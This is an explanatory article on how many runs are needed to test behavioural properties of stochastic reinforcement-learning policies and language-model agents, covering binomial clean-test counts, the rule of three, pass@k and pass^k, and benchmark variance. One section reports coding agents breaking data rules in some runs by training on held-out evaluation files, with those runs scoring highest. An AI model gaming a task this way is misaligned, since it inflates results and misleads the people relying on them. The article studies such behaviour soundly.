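# How many runs are needed to check a behavioural property of a stochastic reinforcement-learning policy

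## Policies, runs, properties and error probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program) learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is often a neural network. A language model that draws its next command from a list of probabilities is also a policy. Many policies act partly at random, or in surroundings that are partly random, so the same policy can complete a task once and fail at it the next time. A tester who wants to know whether a policy does something unwanted therefore has to repeat the task. Deciding how many times requires elementary probability and a few exact definitions.

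### A policy on slippery ice

Frozen Lake is a small grid game from Gymnasium, a widely used Python library of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Its standard map has sixteen cells, with S for the start, G for the goal, F for frozen ground and H for a hole:

```
SFFF
FHFH
FFFH
HFFG
```

On each turn the agent chooses to move left, down, right or up. Under the rules in Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If it chooses left, for example, it is equally likely to move left, up or down. A move into the edge of the board leaves it where it was. The game ends when the agent falls into a hole, reaches the goal or has made 100 moves.

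Chance can enter such a game through the policy, which assigns a probability to each action. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cell where the agent goes left with probability 0.4, down with 0.2, right with 0.1 and up with 0.3. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The outcome of the action can also be random, as it is here because of the slip. In many environments, the starting state is random too. Frozen Lake always starts the agent in the same corner, though it can generate a random map with the holes in new places.

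A deterministic policy can still be very unpredictable, because the environment may supply all the randomness. Without slips, the textbook's shortest-path policy always reaches the goal in six moves. On slippery ice, the same policy reaches the goal within 100 moves with probability 0.045, and with no time limit it would fall into a hole in 96% of its attempts. A policy's failure rate is therefore defined only for a specified environment.

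### Runs and behavioural properties

A run is one complete episode of the policy in its environment, from a fresh start to an end condition. Dive into Deep Learning's *Markov Decision Process (MDP)* calls the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards a trajectory. Testers count runs rather than single moves because the moves within a run depend on one another, since where one slip leaves the agent determines what the next slip can do to it. The textbook also computes an optimal policy for the slippery lake that values early success a little more than late success. This policy risks a fall on its next move in only one cell, the frozen one between the two holes in the second row, where each visit carries a one-in-three chance of falling in. With no time limit, the probability that it falls in during a run is 0.22.

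A behavioural property is a yes-or-no statement about a run. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) tested agents on Frozen Lake against two such properties. The first is that the agent never falls into a hole within a set number of steps (100 on the small map). The second is that it never takes more than that number of steps to reach a terminal state. The wording needs care because a hole is a terminal state, so a run that falls into a hole on its second move satisfies the second property. A tester can also turn a numerical score into a property by picking a cut-off, such as "the total reward is at least 50".

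The violation probability, p, is the true chance that a single run breaks the property. It depends on the policy, the environment and the property, including any time limit. For the textbook's optimal policy, the property "reaches the goal within 100 moves" has p = 0.27. The property "never falls into a hole within 100 moves" has p slightly below 0.22, because the limit stops some runs before they would have fallen into a hole.

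Small changes to a policy can also affect p. The code demonstration *FrozenLake-v1* computes the policy most likely to reach the goal when there is no time limit, which succeeds with probability 0.8235. It differs from the textbook's policy only in the third cell of the top row, where it commands up instead of left. The agent can then no longer slide down from that cell into the dangerous one, which lowers the chance of a fall from 0.22 to about 0.18.

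These figures are exact because both works use the game's table of transition probabilities. A tester of a real policy rarely has such a table. In a black-box test, the tester sees only runs and does not know p.

### Why runs behave like tosses of one coin

Suppose the tester freezes the policy, starts every run under the same conditions and lets no run influence another (an assumption that some test set-ups break). Each run then violates the property with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier runs. The runs behave like flips of a biased coin, so p is all the tester needs to know about the policy to model the number of violations in a given number of runs, however large the network or long the runs.

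Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, start from the same model. Statistical model checking means checking a formal property by simulating many runs and applying a statistical test or interval. For a yes-or-no property, each run is a Bernoulli trial, that is, one experiment with two possible results, and the number of violations in k runs follows the binomial distribution:

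$$P(j \text{ violations in } k \text{ runs}) = \binom{k}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{k-j}$$

The factor $p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$ is the chance of j violations and k − j clean runs in one particular order. The binomial coefficient is the number of possible orders.

The textbook's optimal policy violates the property "reaches the goal within 100 moves" with probability p = 0.27 on each run. The probability that three runs all satisfy the property is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.389. A single violation may occur in the first, second or third run, each with probability 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.144, so the probability of exactly one violation is 0.432. Two violations have probability 0.160 and three have 0.020. One violation is therefore the most likely result, but no violations is only slightly less likely.

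Larger batches show the same scatter. *FrozenLake-v1* reports two batches of 100 runs of one policy, with the usual 100-move limit. The agent reached the goal 77 times in one batch and 70 in the other. A gap of this size is unremarkable, because the number of successes in a batch of 100 has a binomial standard deviation of about four when the success rate is near three quarters. The relative scatter shrinks with more runs. In the textbook's 2,000 simulated runs of its own optimal policy, the success rate was 0.736, against an exact value of 0.730.

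### The threshold and the error probability

Since p is unknown, the tester has to choose a threshold in advance, p\*, which is the smallest violation probability they want to be able to detect or rule out. It usually comes from a requirement. For example, "The agent must stay out of the holes in 99% of runs" gives p\* = 0.01. The threshold cannot be zero, because a fault can always be too rare for a given number of runs to rule out.

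The error probability, ε, is the chance that the test fails to detect a policy whose violation probability is p\* or more. It is fixed before testing and cannot be zero, because such a policy can complete every test run without a violation by chance.

Both p\* and ε are small probabilities, often 0.01 or 0.05, and people mix them up, but p\* is a rate per run and ε is a rate per whole test. If a thousand testers each carry out 299 runs of a policy that violates the property in exactly 1% of its runs (p\* = 0.01), they see about three violations each on average, but about 50 of the thousand see none (ε = 0.05).

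Christensen and colleagues write that after a clean test "the property holds with probability 1 − ε". With ε = 0.05, this 95% is the reliability of the test procedure for a policy at the threshold, while the agent is required to behave well in 99% of its runs. The loose wording adds to the confusion, because a reader could take it to mean that the agent behaves well in 95% of its runs.

Swapping p\* and ε gives the wrong number of runs. Detecting p\* = 0.01 with ε = 0.05 takes 299 runs, while detecting p\* = 0.05 with ε = 0.01 takes only 90. A tester who needed the first but swapped the values would stop after 90 runs. The probability of seeing no violations in those runs from a policy with a violation probability of 1% is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40, instead of the intended 0.05.

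Requiring more reliability (a lower ε) adds fairly few runs, while detecting rarer faults (a lower p\*) increases the number of runs roughly in proportion to their rarity. In the calculations of Christensen and colleagues, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.02 at p\* = 0.01 raises the run count from 299 to 390, and lowering p\* from 0.01 to 0.001 at ε = 0.05 raises it from 299 to 2,995.

### One trained policy, or the algorithm that trained it

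Everything so far concerns a single trained policy. Training again from scratch with a new random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, produces a new policy with its own p. This is easy to confuse with testing the same policy again, because much of the research literature calls a whole training session a "run", and because simulators also use seeds during testing. Changing only the evaluation seed gives another run of the same policy, with the same p.

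Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure variability across training sessions separately from variability across "rollouts" (repeated episodes) of a trained policy. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe significant differences in performance between separately trained agents with identical configurations, and found similar levels of variation in the algorithms DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that safety validation becomes harder if separate training sessions of one algorithm can end in different behaviour.

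Repeating runs and repeating training measure different things. Suppose that nine training sessions in ten yield a policy that never violates the property, and the tenth yields one that violates it in half its runs. A tester who trains once and carries out 299 runs will almost certainly learn which kind of policy that session produced, but almost nothing about what the next session would produce. A tester who trains 299 policies and runs each once will see violations in about 5% of the runs. That is the correct rate for the algorithm, but not for any single policy, since each has a p of either 0 or 0.5.

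The relevant figure depends on what people will deploy. They need repeated runs of the same policy if they deploy one frozen policy. If they plan to retrain every month, the old test gives little evidence about the new policy, and they will have to test again or study the training process itself.

### Four questions with different run counts

"How many runs are enough?" can mean at least four things, and the answers differ by a factor of about sixty. To make them comparable, we use ε = 0.05 throughout and take 1% as the violation probability of interest.

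The question that takes the fewest runs to answer is whether the test would have exposed a policy that violates the property in 1% of runs or more. In a clean test, the policy passes only if no run violates the property. With 299 independent runs, a clean test has at least a 95% chance of exposing such a policy.

Sometimes the tester needs to see every kind of outcome, not just one violation. For example, a delivery robot might go wrong in ten distinct ways. If each occurs in 1% of runs, the tester needs about 530 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten at least once. This is an instance of the coupon collector's problem.

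Other testers can accept occasional failures and want to know whether p is above or below a threshold. A clean test suits them poorly because it can fail a policy whose violation probability is acceptable, which is called a false alarm. If they would accept p = 0.005, for example, a policy with that violation probability still has a 78% chance of producing at least one violation in 299 runs and so failing the test. To reduce the risk of false alarms, they have to allow some violations and collect more runs. Distinguishing p = 0.005 from p = 0.01 with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction takes about 3,100 runs, and the number rises steeply as the two values get closer.

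The most expensive question is how large p is. Budde and colleagues give a standard bound for an interval that reaches a distance w to either side of the observed rate (they write ε for this distance and δ for the error probability, which is one more chance to confuse the symbols). In the notation used above, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2w^{2}}$$

For w = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 this comes to 18,445 runs. The bound holds for any p, and sharper methods need fewer runs, particularly when p is close to 0 or 1. Even with this many runs, the interval may be too wide to distinguish a policy that fails once in a thousand runs from one that fails once in a hundred. Estimating p with this bound takes about sixty times as many runs as checking only whether a 1% fault would have shown up.

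## Why one run, or a few, can mislead

If a policy violates a property in 1% of its runs (p = 0.01), a single run will show no violation 99% of the time, and ten runs will show none about 90% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. Even with p = 0.1, ten runs will show no violation 35% of the time and three runs will show none 73% of the time, so three runs without a violation rule out very little.

The opposite error is to take one bad run for the policy's normal behaviour. The optimal Frozen Lake policy fails to reach the goal in 27% of runs, so about a quarter of testers who run it once will see it fail. If they look only at the outcome, they cannot tell it from the shortest-path policy, which fails more than 95% of the time. Ten runs are still too few to estimate a small violation rate, because the observed rate has to be a multiple of 10%. For a policy with p = 0.01, the tester sees 0% (with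 probability 0.90), 10% (with probability 0.09) or, rarely, a higher rate, and none of these is close to the true rate of 1%.

When two policies are compared, both estimates are noisy. If one policy violates the property with probability 0.01 per run and the other with probability 0.1, and each gets ten runs, there is a 32% chance that neither shows a violation and they look equally safe.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

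Language-model agents show the same scatter. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with automated tests to check the agent's fixes. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the program that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

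Benchmark papers usually call one attempt at every task a "run". Here, a "run" is one attempt at one task, and a "sweep" is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks. A sweep's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the coding model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% on one scaffold with nothing changed between sweeps. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from one sweep of each system, and some of those improvements could be due to chance.

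Scatter of this size is roughly what chance alone would produce. If the outcomes on different tasks are independent, the score on a sweep of 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most 2.1 points when the average score is 34.4%. The configuration with that average had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is lower because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and those tasks add little variation.

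Some researchers don't find this variation troubling. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, ran the full benchmark three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, with no change in the models' ranking. Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar range (0.7 to 1.8). Whether such a spread is small depends on how far apart the agents' scores are. Part of the spread may come from the grader, since a language model that graded the same recorded attempts three times gave scores with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points.

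### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

At temperature 0, a language model always takes the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word), so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text. But the six temperature-0 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Four varied more than the same model and scaffold at its usual temperature, and none varied less.

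The main cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware groups its sums. A post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the primary reason that nearly all such services are nondeterministic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the graphics processors as causes.

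The rounding differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are nearly equal, and every later token depends on the one chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at one task, both at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "search for" a piece of code in one attempt and "check" the source code in the other. The first wording led to a search of a single file and a failed patch in the wrong place, while the second led to a search of the whole directory and a correct fix. With DeepSWE-preview on the same scaffold, lowering the temperature from its usual value to 0 delayed the first difference between two attempts from a median of token 5 to token 56, but did not prevent it.

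Shorter tasks leave less room for such cascades. *MemCode* (2026) ran a 1,540-question test about long conversations six times at temperature 0, and the highest and lowest scores differed by only 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions.

Engineers can remove the rounding differences with routines that give the same result at any batch size, but these routines are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original version from Thinking Machines Lab. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required determinism forced ten others through the slower routines and cut total throughput by 56%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt these routines, but *LLM-42* says they are used mostly for debugging and verification.

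Determinism would also solve only part of the tester's problem. A fully deterministic agent repeats the same run every time, so a second run adds no information, and the outcome may depend on a near-tie that a slightly different prompt would have resolved differently. Other variation comes from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list retrieved documents, live web pages, databases and time-outs as sources, and point out that fixing the random seed cannot stop a web page from changing.

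### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who repeat a task often report two scores. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 1 they coincide in pass@1, the ordinary success rate. If an agent solves a particular task with probability q on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = q^k$$

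For a benchmark, the researcher averages these over the tasks. Since q is unknown, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate each task's contribution to the two averages from repeated attempts. If s of the m attempts at a task succeed, the task contributes

$$1-\frac{\binom{m-s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \ \text{ to pass@}k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \ \text{ to pass}^{\wedge}k$$

Suppose an agent solves a task in seven of ten attempts. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts, 21 contain only successes, so the task contributes 21/252 = 0.083 to pass^5. It contributes 1 to pass@5, because only three attempts failed and any five must include a success. Raising the observed success rate of 0.7 to the fifth power would give 0.168, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

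DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold had an average success rate (pass@1) of 34.4%. In five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time (pass^5), 37.4% sometimes and 47.1% never, so it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5). This split can't be worked out from the average alone. If the agent had a 34.4% chance on every task, pass^5 would be 0.5% and pass@5 would be 88%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both would be 34.4%. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent across attempts but still far from fully consistent. On the other scaffold, it had a pass@1 of 63.5% and solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts.

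The pass@k score suits a user who can try again and recognise a good result. For a behavioural property where a single violation does harm, the relevant score is pass^k. If a success means a run without a violation, and p is the chance of a violation in one run, pass^k for a given task is (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k runs are free of violations. An agent with p = 0.01 has a pass^1 of 99% and a pass^100 of 37%.

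### The same agent on the same task

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, reports that two sweeps can have nearly identical success rates but disagree on many individual tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gives partial credit, shows how much an agent's score on one task can vary between runs. It set agents 106 office tasks in real business software and restored the software to the same starting state before each run. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 of the available marks in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10.

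Shi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases are probably not typical. Across the whole benchmark, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher than a single run, averaged over four models. The paper labels this measure pass@3, but it averages the best partial scores rather than giving the share of tasks solved. Shi and colleagues also suggest that a model which scored 0.10 three times in a row on the expense claim has a deterministic fault. Three runs are weak evidence for this, because an agent that did better in 30% of its runs would still produce three low scores 34% of the time.

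The benchmark in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) has 32 cases, made by pairing each of 16 programming scenarios with a neutral and an irritable simulated user. Podivilov and colleagues ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 on every case five times. The overall quality score varied little, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. In the automated checks, however, 15 cases passed all five times, one failed all five times and the other 16 gave mixed results. Those 16 are half the benchmark, although the paper describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. Even the 15 cases that always passed may include some unstable ones, since an agent that fails a case 10% of the time passes it five times in a row 59% of the time.

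The share of tasks whose results vary between runs depends heavily on the set-up. *ContractBench* (2026) used temperature 0, a simulated clock and seeded randomness, and ran each task three times. Eight of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation, and the other 25 were essentially deterministic. The eight were the tasks that required the agent to adapt to tight deadlines or limits on how often it could send requests.

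### How many repetitions a comparison needs

Power analysis is the calculation, before an experiment, of how many repetitions it takes to detect a difference of a given size. Let σ be the standard deviation of one sweep's score, Δ the true difference between two agents' average scores and n the number of sweeps of each agent. The difference between the two observed averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A test at the usual 5% significance level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To get past that line 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, so

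$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

With the median spread that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 sweeps of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Their results for the smallest, median and largest spreads are:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
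| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 sweeps | 51 sweeps |
| 2 points | 2 sweeps | 9 sweeps | 13 sweeps |
| 5 points | 1 sweep | 2 sweeps | 3 sweeps |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, and 36 sweeps of 500 tasks are 18,000 runs per agent. The formula assumes that σ is known and that scores follow a normal distribution. The smallest entries are therefore somewhat doubtful, because a tester with one sweep per agent cannot check σ. The result also applies only to these 500 tasks, and the agents might rank differently on another set.

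Choosing an agent for one particular job is harder because there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each program on flights the agents had never seen, by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using the average of three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

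One unlucky run can create an apparent difference. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison over five tasks where one configuration led by 0.054. A single task, where it led by 0.300, accounted for the whole difference. Over three repetitions, the lead on that task fell to zero and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from chance.

### From reinforcement learning to agent benchmarks

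Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem earlier, mostly with repeated training rather than repeated runs of one policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) reported difficulty in reproducing published baselines. Two groups of five training sessions of the same algorithm, with different seeds, could look like two different algorithms. As Jarmak recounts, the paper also found that unreported choices of seeds, environments and evaluation points let researchers present an ordinary fluctuation as a record result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) showed that the move to computationally demanding benchmarks had led researchers to run only a few training sessions per task. It became recommended practice to report intervals, along with averages that a few extreme results cannot dominate.

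According to *Confident and Wrong* (2026), most of the well-known benchmarks for language-model agents report results from single runs. Three repetitions are now common among the more careful ones. For example, *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports the mean success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 for one configuration, but omits confidence intervals because three repetitions are too few. By the formula above, three sweeps with σ = 1.5 can reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. The leading scores on a leaderboard are often closer than that. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 254 submissions to SWE-bench and found that the top two entries on the Verified set had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks.

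### Stable averages and rare behaviour

More repetitions make an average more precise, but the average can still fail to show a rare behaviour. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the agent had broken the task's data rules in ten of the 312 runs in the six-pairing experiment, either by training on a file reserved for evaluation or by computing features from the batch of flights it was supposed to score. Excluding these runs only reduced the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages from 0.0098 to 0.0095. Yet the seven highest scores in the experiment all came from these ten runs, so a team that kept its highest-scoring result would have been unusually likely to pick a run that broke the rules.

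At that rate, about 3%, there is a 91% chance that three runs will show no rule-breaking. Two of the six pairings had none in 52 runs each, but a pairing that breaks the rules in 3% of runs would have the same result about one time in five.

The average success rate is a poor way to detect a rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand, and makes each of those runs fail, lowers the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. With σ = 1.5, detecting a difference that small would take about 3,500 sweeps, or nearly 1.8 million runs, of each agent. If the behaviour does not affect success, it will not show in the score however many sweeps are run. A tester who checks every run for the behaviour itself needs only 2,995 runs, about six sweeps, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, provided the check can recognise it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka searched the delivered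 code for two kinds of rule-breaking, and they acknowledge that they would have missed a kind they had not thought to look for.

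## How many clean runs are needed, and what they show

To plan a clean test, in which a single violation fails the policy, the tester only has to work out how likely a bad policy is to get through every run. A policy with violation probability p gets through k independent runs with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^{k}$$

The tester wants this chance to be at most ε for any faulty policy, meaning one with a violation probability of p\* or more. A higher p makes a clean sequence less likely, so the faulty policy that is hardest to catch has p exactly equal to p\*. A test long enough for that policy is long enough for all the worse ones. The requirement is therefore (1 − p\*)^k ≤ ε, or, after taking logarithms, k ln(1 − p\*) ≤ ln ε. Since ln(1 − p\*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

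$$k \ge \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln(1-p^{*})}$$

For p\* = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, which rounds up to 299 runs. When p\* is small, ln(1 − p\*) is very close to −p\*, so k is roughly ln(1/ε)/p\*. This approximation gives 300 runs here, and it always errs towards slightly too many.

| Threshold p\* | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
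| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

The formula also applies outside reinforcement learning. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a trial of a bronchitis treatment, used it to decide how many patients to recruit. It gave 48.4 patients for a 6% chance of an adverse reaction and 95% confidence of seeing one. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, apply the formula to policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work, and get 45 clean runs for p\* = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

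### Why a smaller ε is cheap and a smaller p\* is expensive

Within a row of the table, reducing the error probability ε fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, takes only 2.3 times as many runs. Moving down one row takes ten times as many.

Lowering ε takes relatively few extra runs because each clean run multiplies the remaining chance of a miss by 1 − p\*, so the chance shrinks exponentially. With p\* = 0.01, every further 230 clean runs cut it about tenfold. Lowering p\* takes many more runs because the test must then detect policies that violate the property less often. A policy with p = 0.01 produces one violation per hundred runs on average, while one with p = 0.001 produces one per thousand, so the same evidence takes ten times as many runs. Every run count in the ε = 0.05 column is about 3/p\*, which is enough for a policy at the threshold to produce about three violations on average. When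 three are expected, the chance of seeing none is about e⁻³, or 5%.

Suppose a tester has finished 299 clean runs and then does another 299. If those are clean too, the tester can keep p\* at 0.01 and reduce ε by a factor of twenty, from 0.05 to 0.0025, or keep ε at 0.05 and halve p\*, from 0.01 to 0.005.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, extends the ε = 0.05 column to 29,956 runs for p\* = 0.0001 and 299,572 for p\* = 0.00001. The paper compares these counts with the sizes of eight sets of test prompts for language models. If each prompt counts as one independent run, seven of the eight sets are large enough for p\* = 0.01, but none is large enough for p\* = 0.001, since the largest has 2,100 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts.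 For much rarer violations, repetition alone becomes impractical.

### What k clean runs rule out

The formula also works backwards. A tester who has already collected k clean runs can ask which violation probabilities would have made that result unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to ε and solving for p gives

$$p_{\max} = 1-\varepsilon^{1/k}$$

Any policy with a violation probability above this value had less than an ε chance of passing. For ε = 0.05, the value is approximately 3/k, which is known as the "rule of three". To derive it, rewrite (1 − p)^k = 0.05 as k ln(1 − p) = −2.996, then replace ln(1 − p) with −p and round 2.996 to 3. For 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6, and for 99.9% it is 6.9.

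| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 |

Three clean runs are thus compatible with a policy that violates the property more than half the time.

The rule is popular in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it when there are more than 30 patients. Surgeons doing keyhole operations had begun to report series with no deaths or even no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues wanted to remind them that a complication could still happen.

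The bound is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators apply 3/n to side effects that were not seen in trials but that patients reported later, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. In an extreme example from Frozen Lake, an agent that always chooses "up" from the starting corner can only stay put or slip left or right along the top row, which has no holes. Its violation probability for "never falls into a hole" is exactly zero, but the 95% upper bound after 299 runs is still 1%.

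That agent also never reaches the goal. To catch policies that stay safe by not doing the task, GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent either breaks the safety limit or fails at the task. One of their policies controlled a simulated walking robot for 10,000 runs without breaking the safety limit. (The upper bound on its violation rate was about 4.5 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10,000, because they had to divide their error probability of 0.1 among nine noise settings.) But the policy failed at its task in 81 of those runs (0.81%), so under the combined definition, a test of any reasonable length that allows no failures would probably have rejected it.

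### Choosing p\* from a requirement or from the size of the deployment

Sometimes a requirement fixes p\* directly. If an operator plans 1,000 runs and can accept five violations on average, p\* is 0.005 and the test takes 598 clean runs at ε = 0.05.

Often the operator wants no violations at all during the deployment. That is a much stricter requirement. Let M be the number of deployed runs, counting every copy of the policy, and let α be the largest acceptable chance that at least one of them violates the property. The deployment stays clean with probability (1 − p)^M, so p\* has to satisfy (1 − p\*)^M = 1 − α. For small α, this makes p\* roughly α/M. Putting it into the formula for k gives

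$$k \ge M\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\alpha)\big)}$$

The number of test runs is therefore a fixed multiple of the number of deployed runs. With ε = 0.05, the multiples are:

| Acceptable chance of any violation in deployment | Clean test runs per deployed run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 28.4 |
| 5% | 58.4 |
| 1% | 298 |

If a delivery robot will make 1,000 trips and the chance of any violation across all of them must be at most 10%, testers need 28,434 clean runs. Few testers can do that many runs without a fast simulator.

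Even if no violations occur, testing a policy for as many runs as the deployment will last gives only weak assurance that the deployment will be free of violations. After 299 clean runs, the tester cannot rule out, at the 5% level, a policy whose probability p of a violation per run is just under 0.01. Such a policy has about a 95% chance of at least one violation in the next 299 runs. This is the worst case consistent with the test at that level. The true p may be far lower, but the clean runs alone do not show that it is.

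### When the true violation probability is below the threshold

A clean test makes no promise about policies with p below p\*. If p\* was too generous, the tester will want to know how likely the test was to catch a somewhat rarer fault. Using k ≈ ln(1/ε)/p\* and (1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk), the chance of a miss is

$$(1-p)^k \approx e^{-(p/p^{*})\ln(1/\varepsilon)} = \varepsilon^{\,p/p^{*}}$$

If the true violation probability is half the threshold, the chance of a miss is the square root of ε. For the 299-run test this is 0.22 instead of 0.05.

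| True p relative to p\* | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice p\* | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| equal to p\* | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| half of p\* | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| a fifth of p\* | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| a tenth of p\* | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Christensen and colleagues calculated the effect of setting the threshold too high and found that the extra chance of a miss depends on ε and on the size of the error relative to p, but hardly on p itself. This is because p and p\* appear in the formula only as a ratio. They advise testers who are unsure about p to choose ε as small as possible, which helps with moderate errors. If p is half of p\*, a test with ε = 0.001 still catches the fault 97% of the time. But if p is a tenth of p\*, even that test misses the fault half the time, and the extra runs would be better used to lower p\*.

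Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high. Christensen and colleagues regard the extra testing as minimal because their test stops at the first violation. If a tester plans 2,995 runs and the policy actually has p = 0.01, the first violation comes after about 100 runs on average. But a flawless policy, which is presumably what most testers hope for, has to complete all 2,995 runs, ten times as many as with p\* = 0.01. A longer test is also more likely to reject a policy whose violation rate is so small that the tester would have accepted it.

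### The probability that a policy which passed is faulty

A faulty policy passes the test with probability ε. After a policy passes 299 runs, the tester wants a different probability, the chance that the policy is faulty given that it passed. Calculating this also requires the prior probability, which is how likely the policy was to be faulty before the test. Passing 299 runs therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has a 95% chance of being sound, although the loose wording of Christensen and colleagues is easily read that way.

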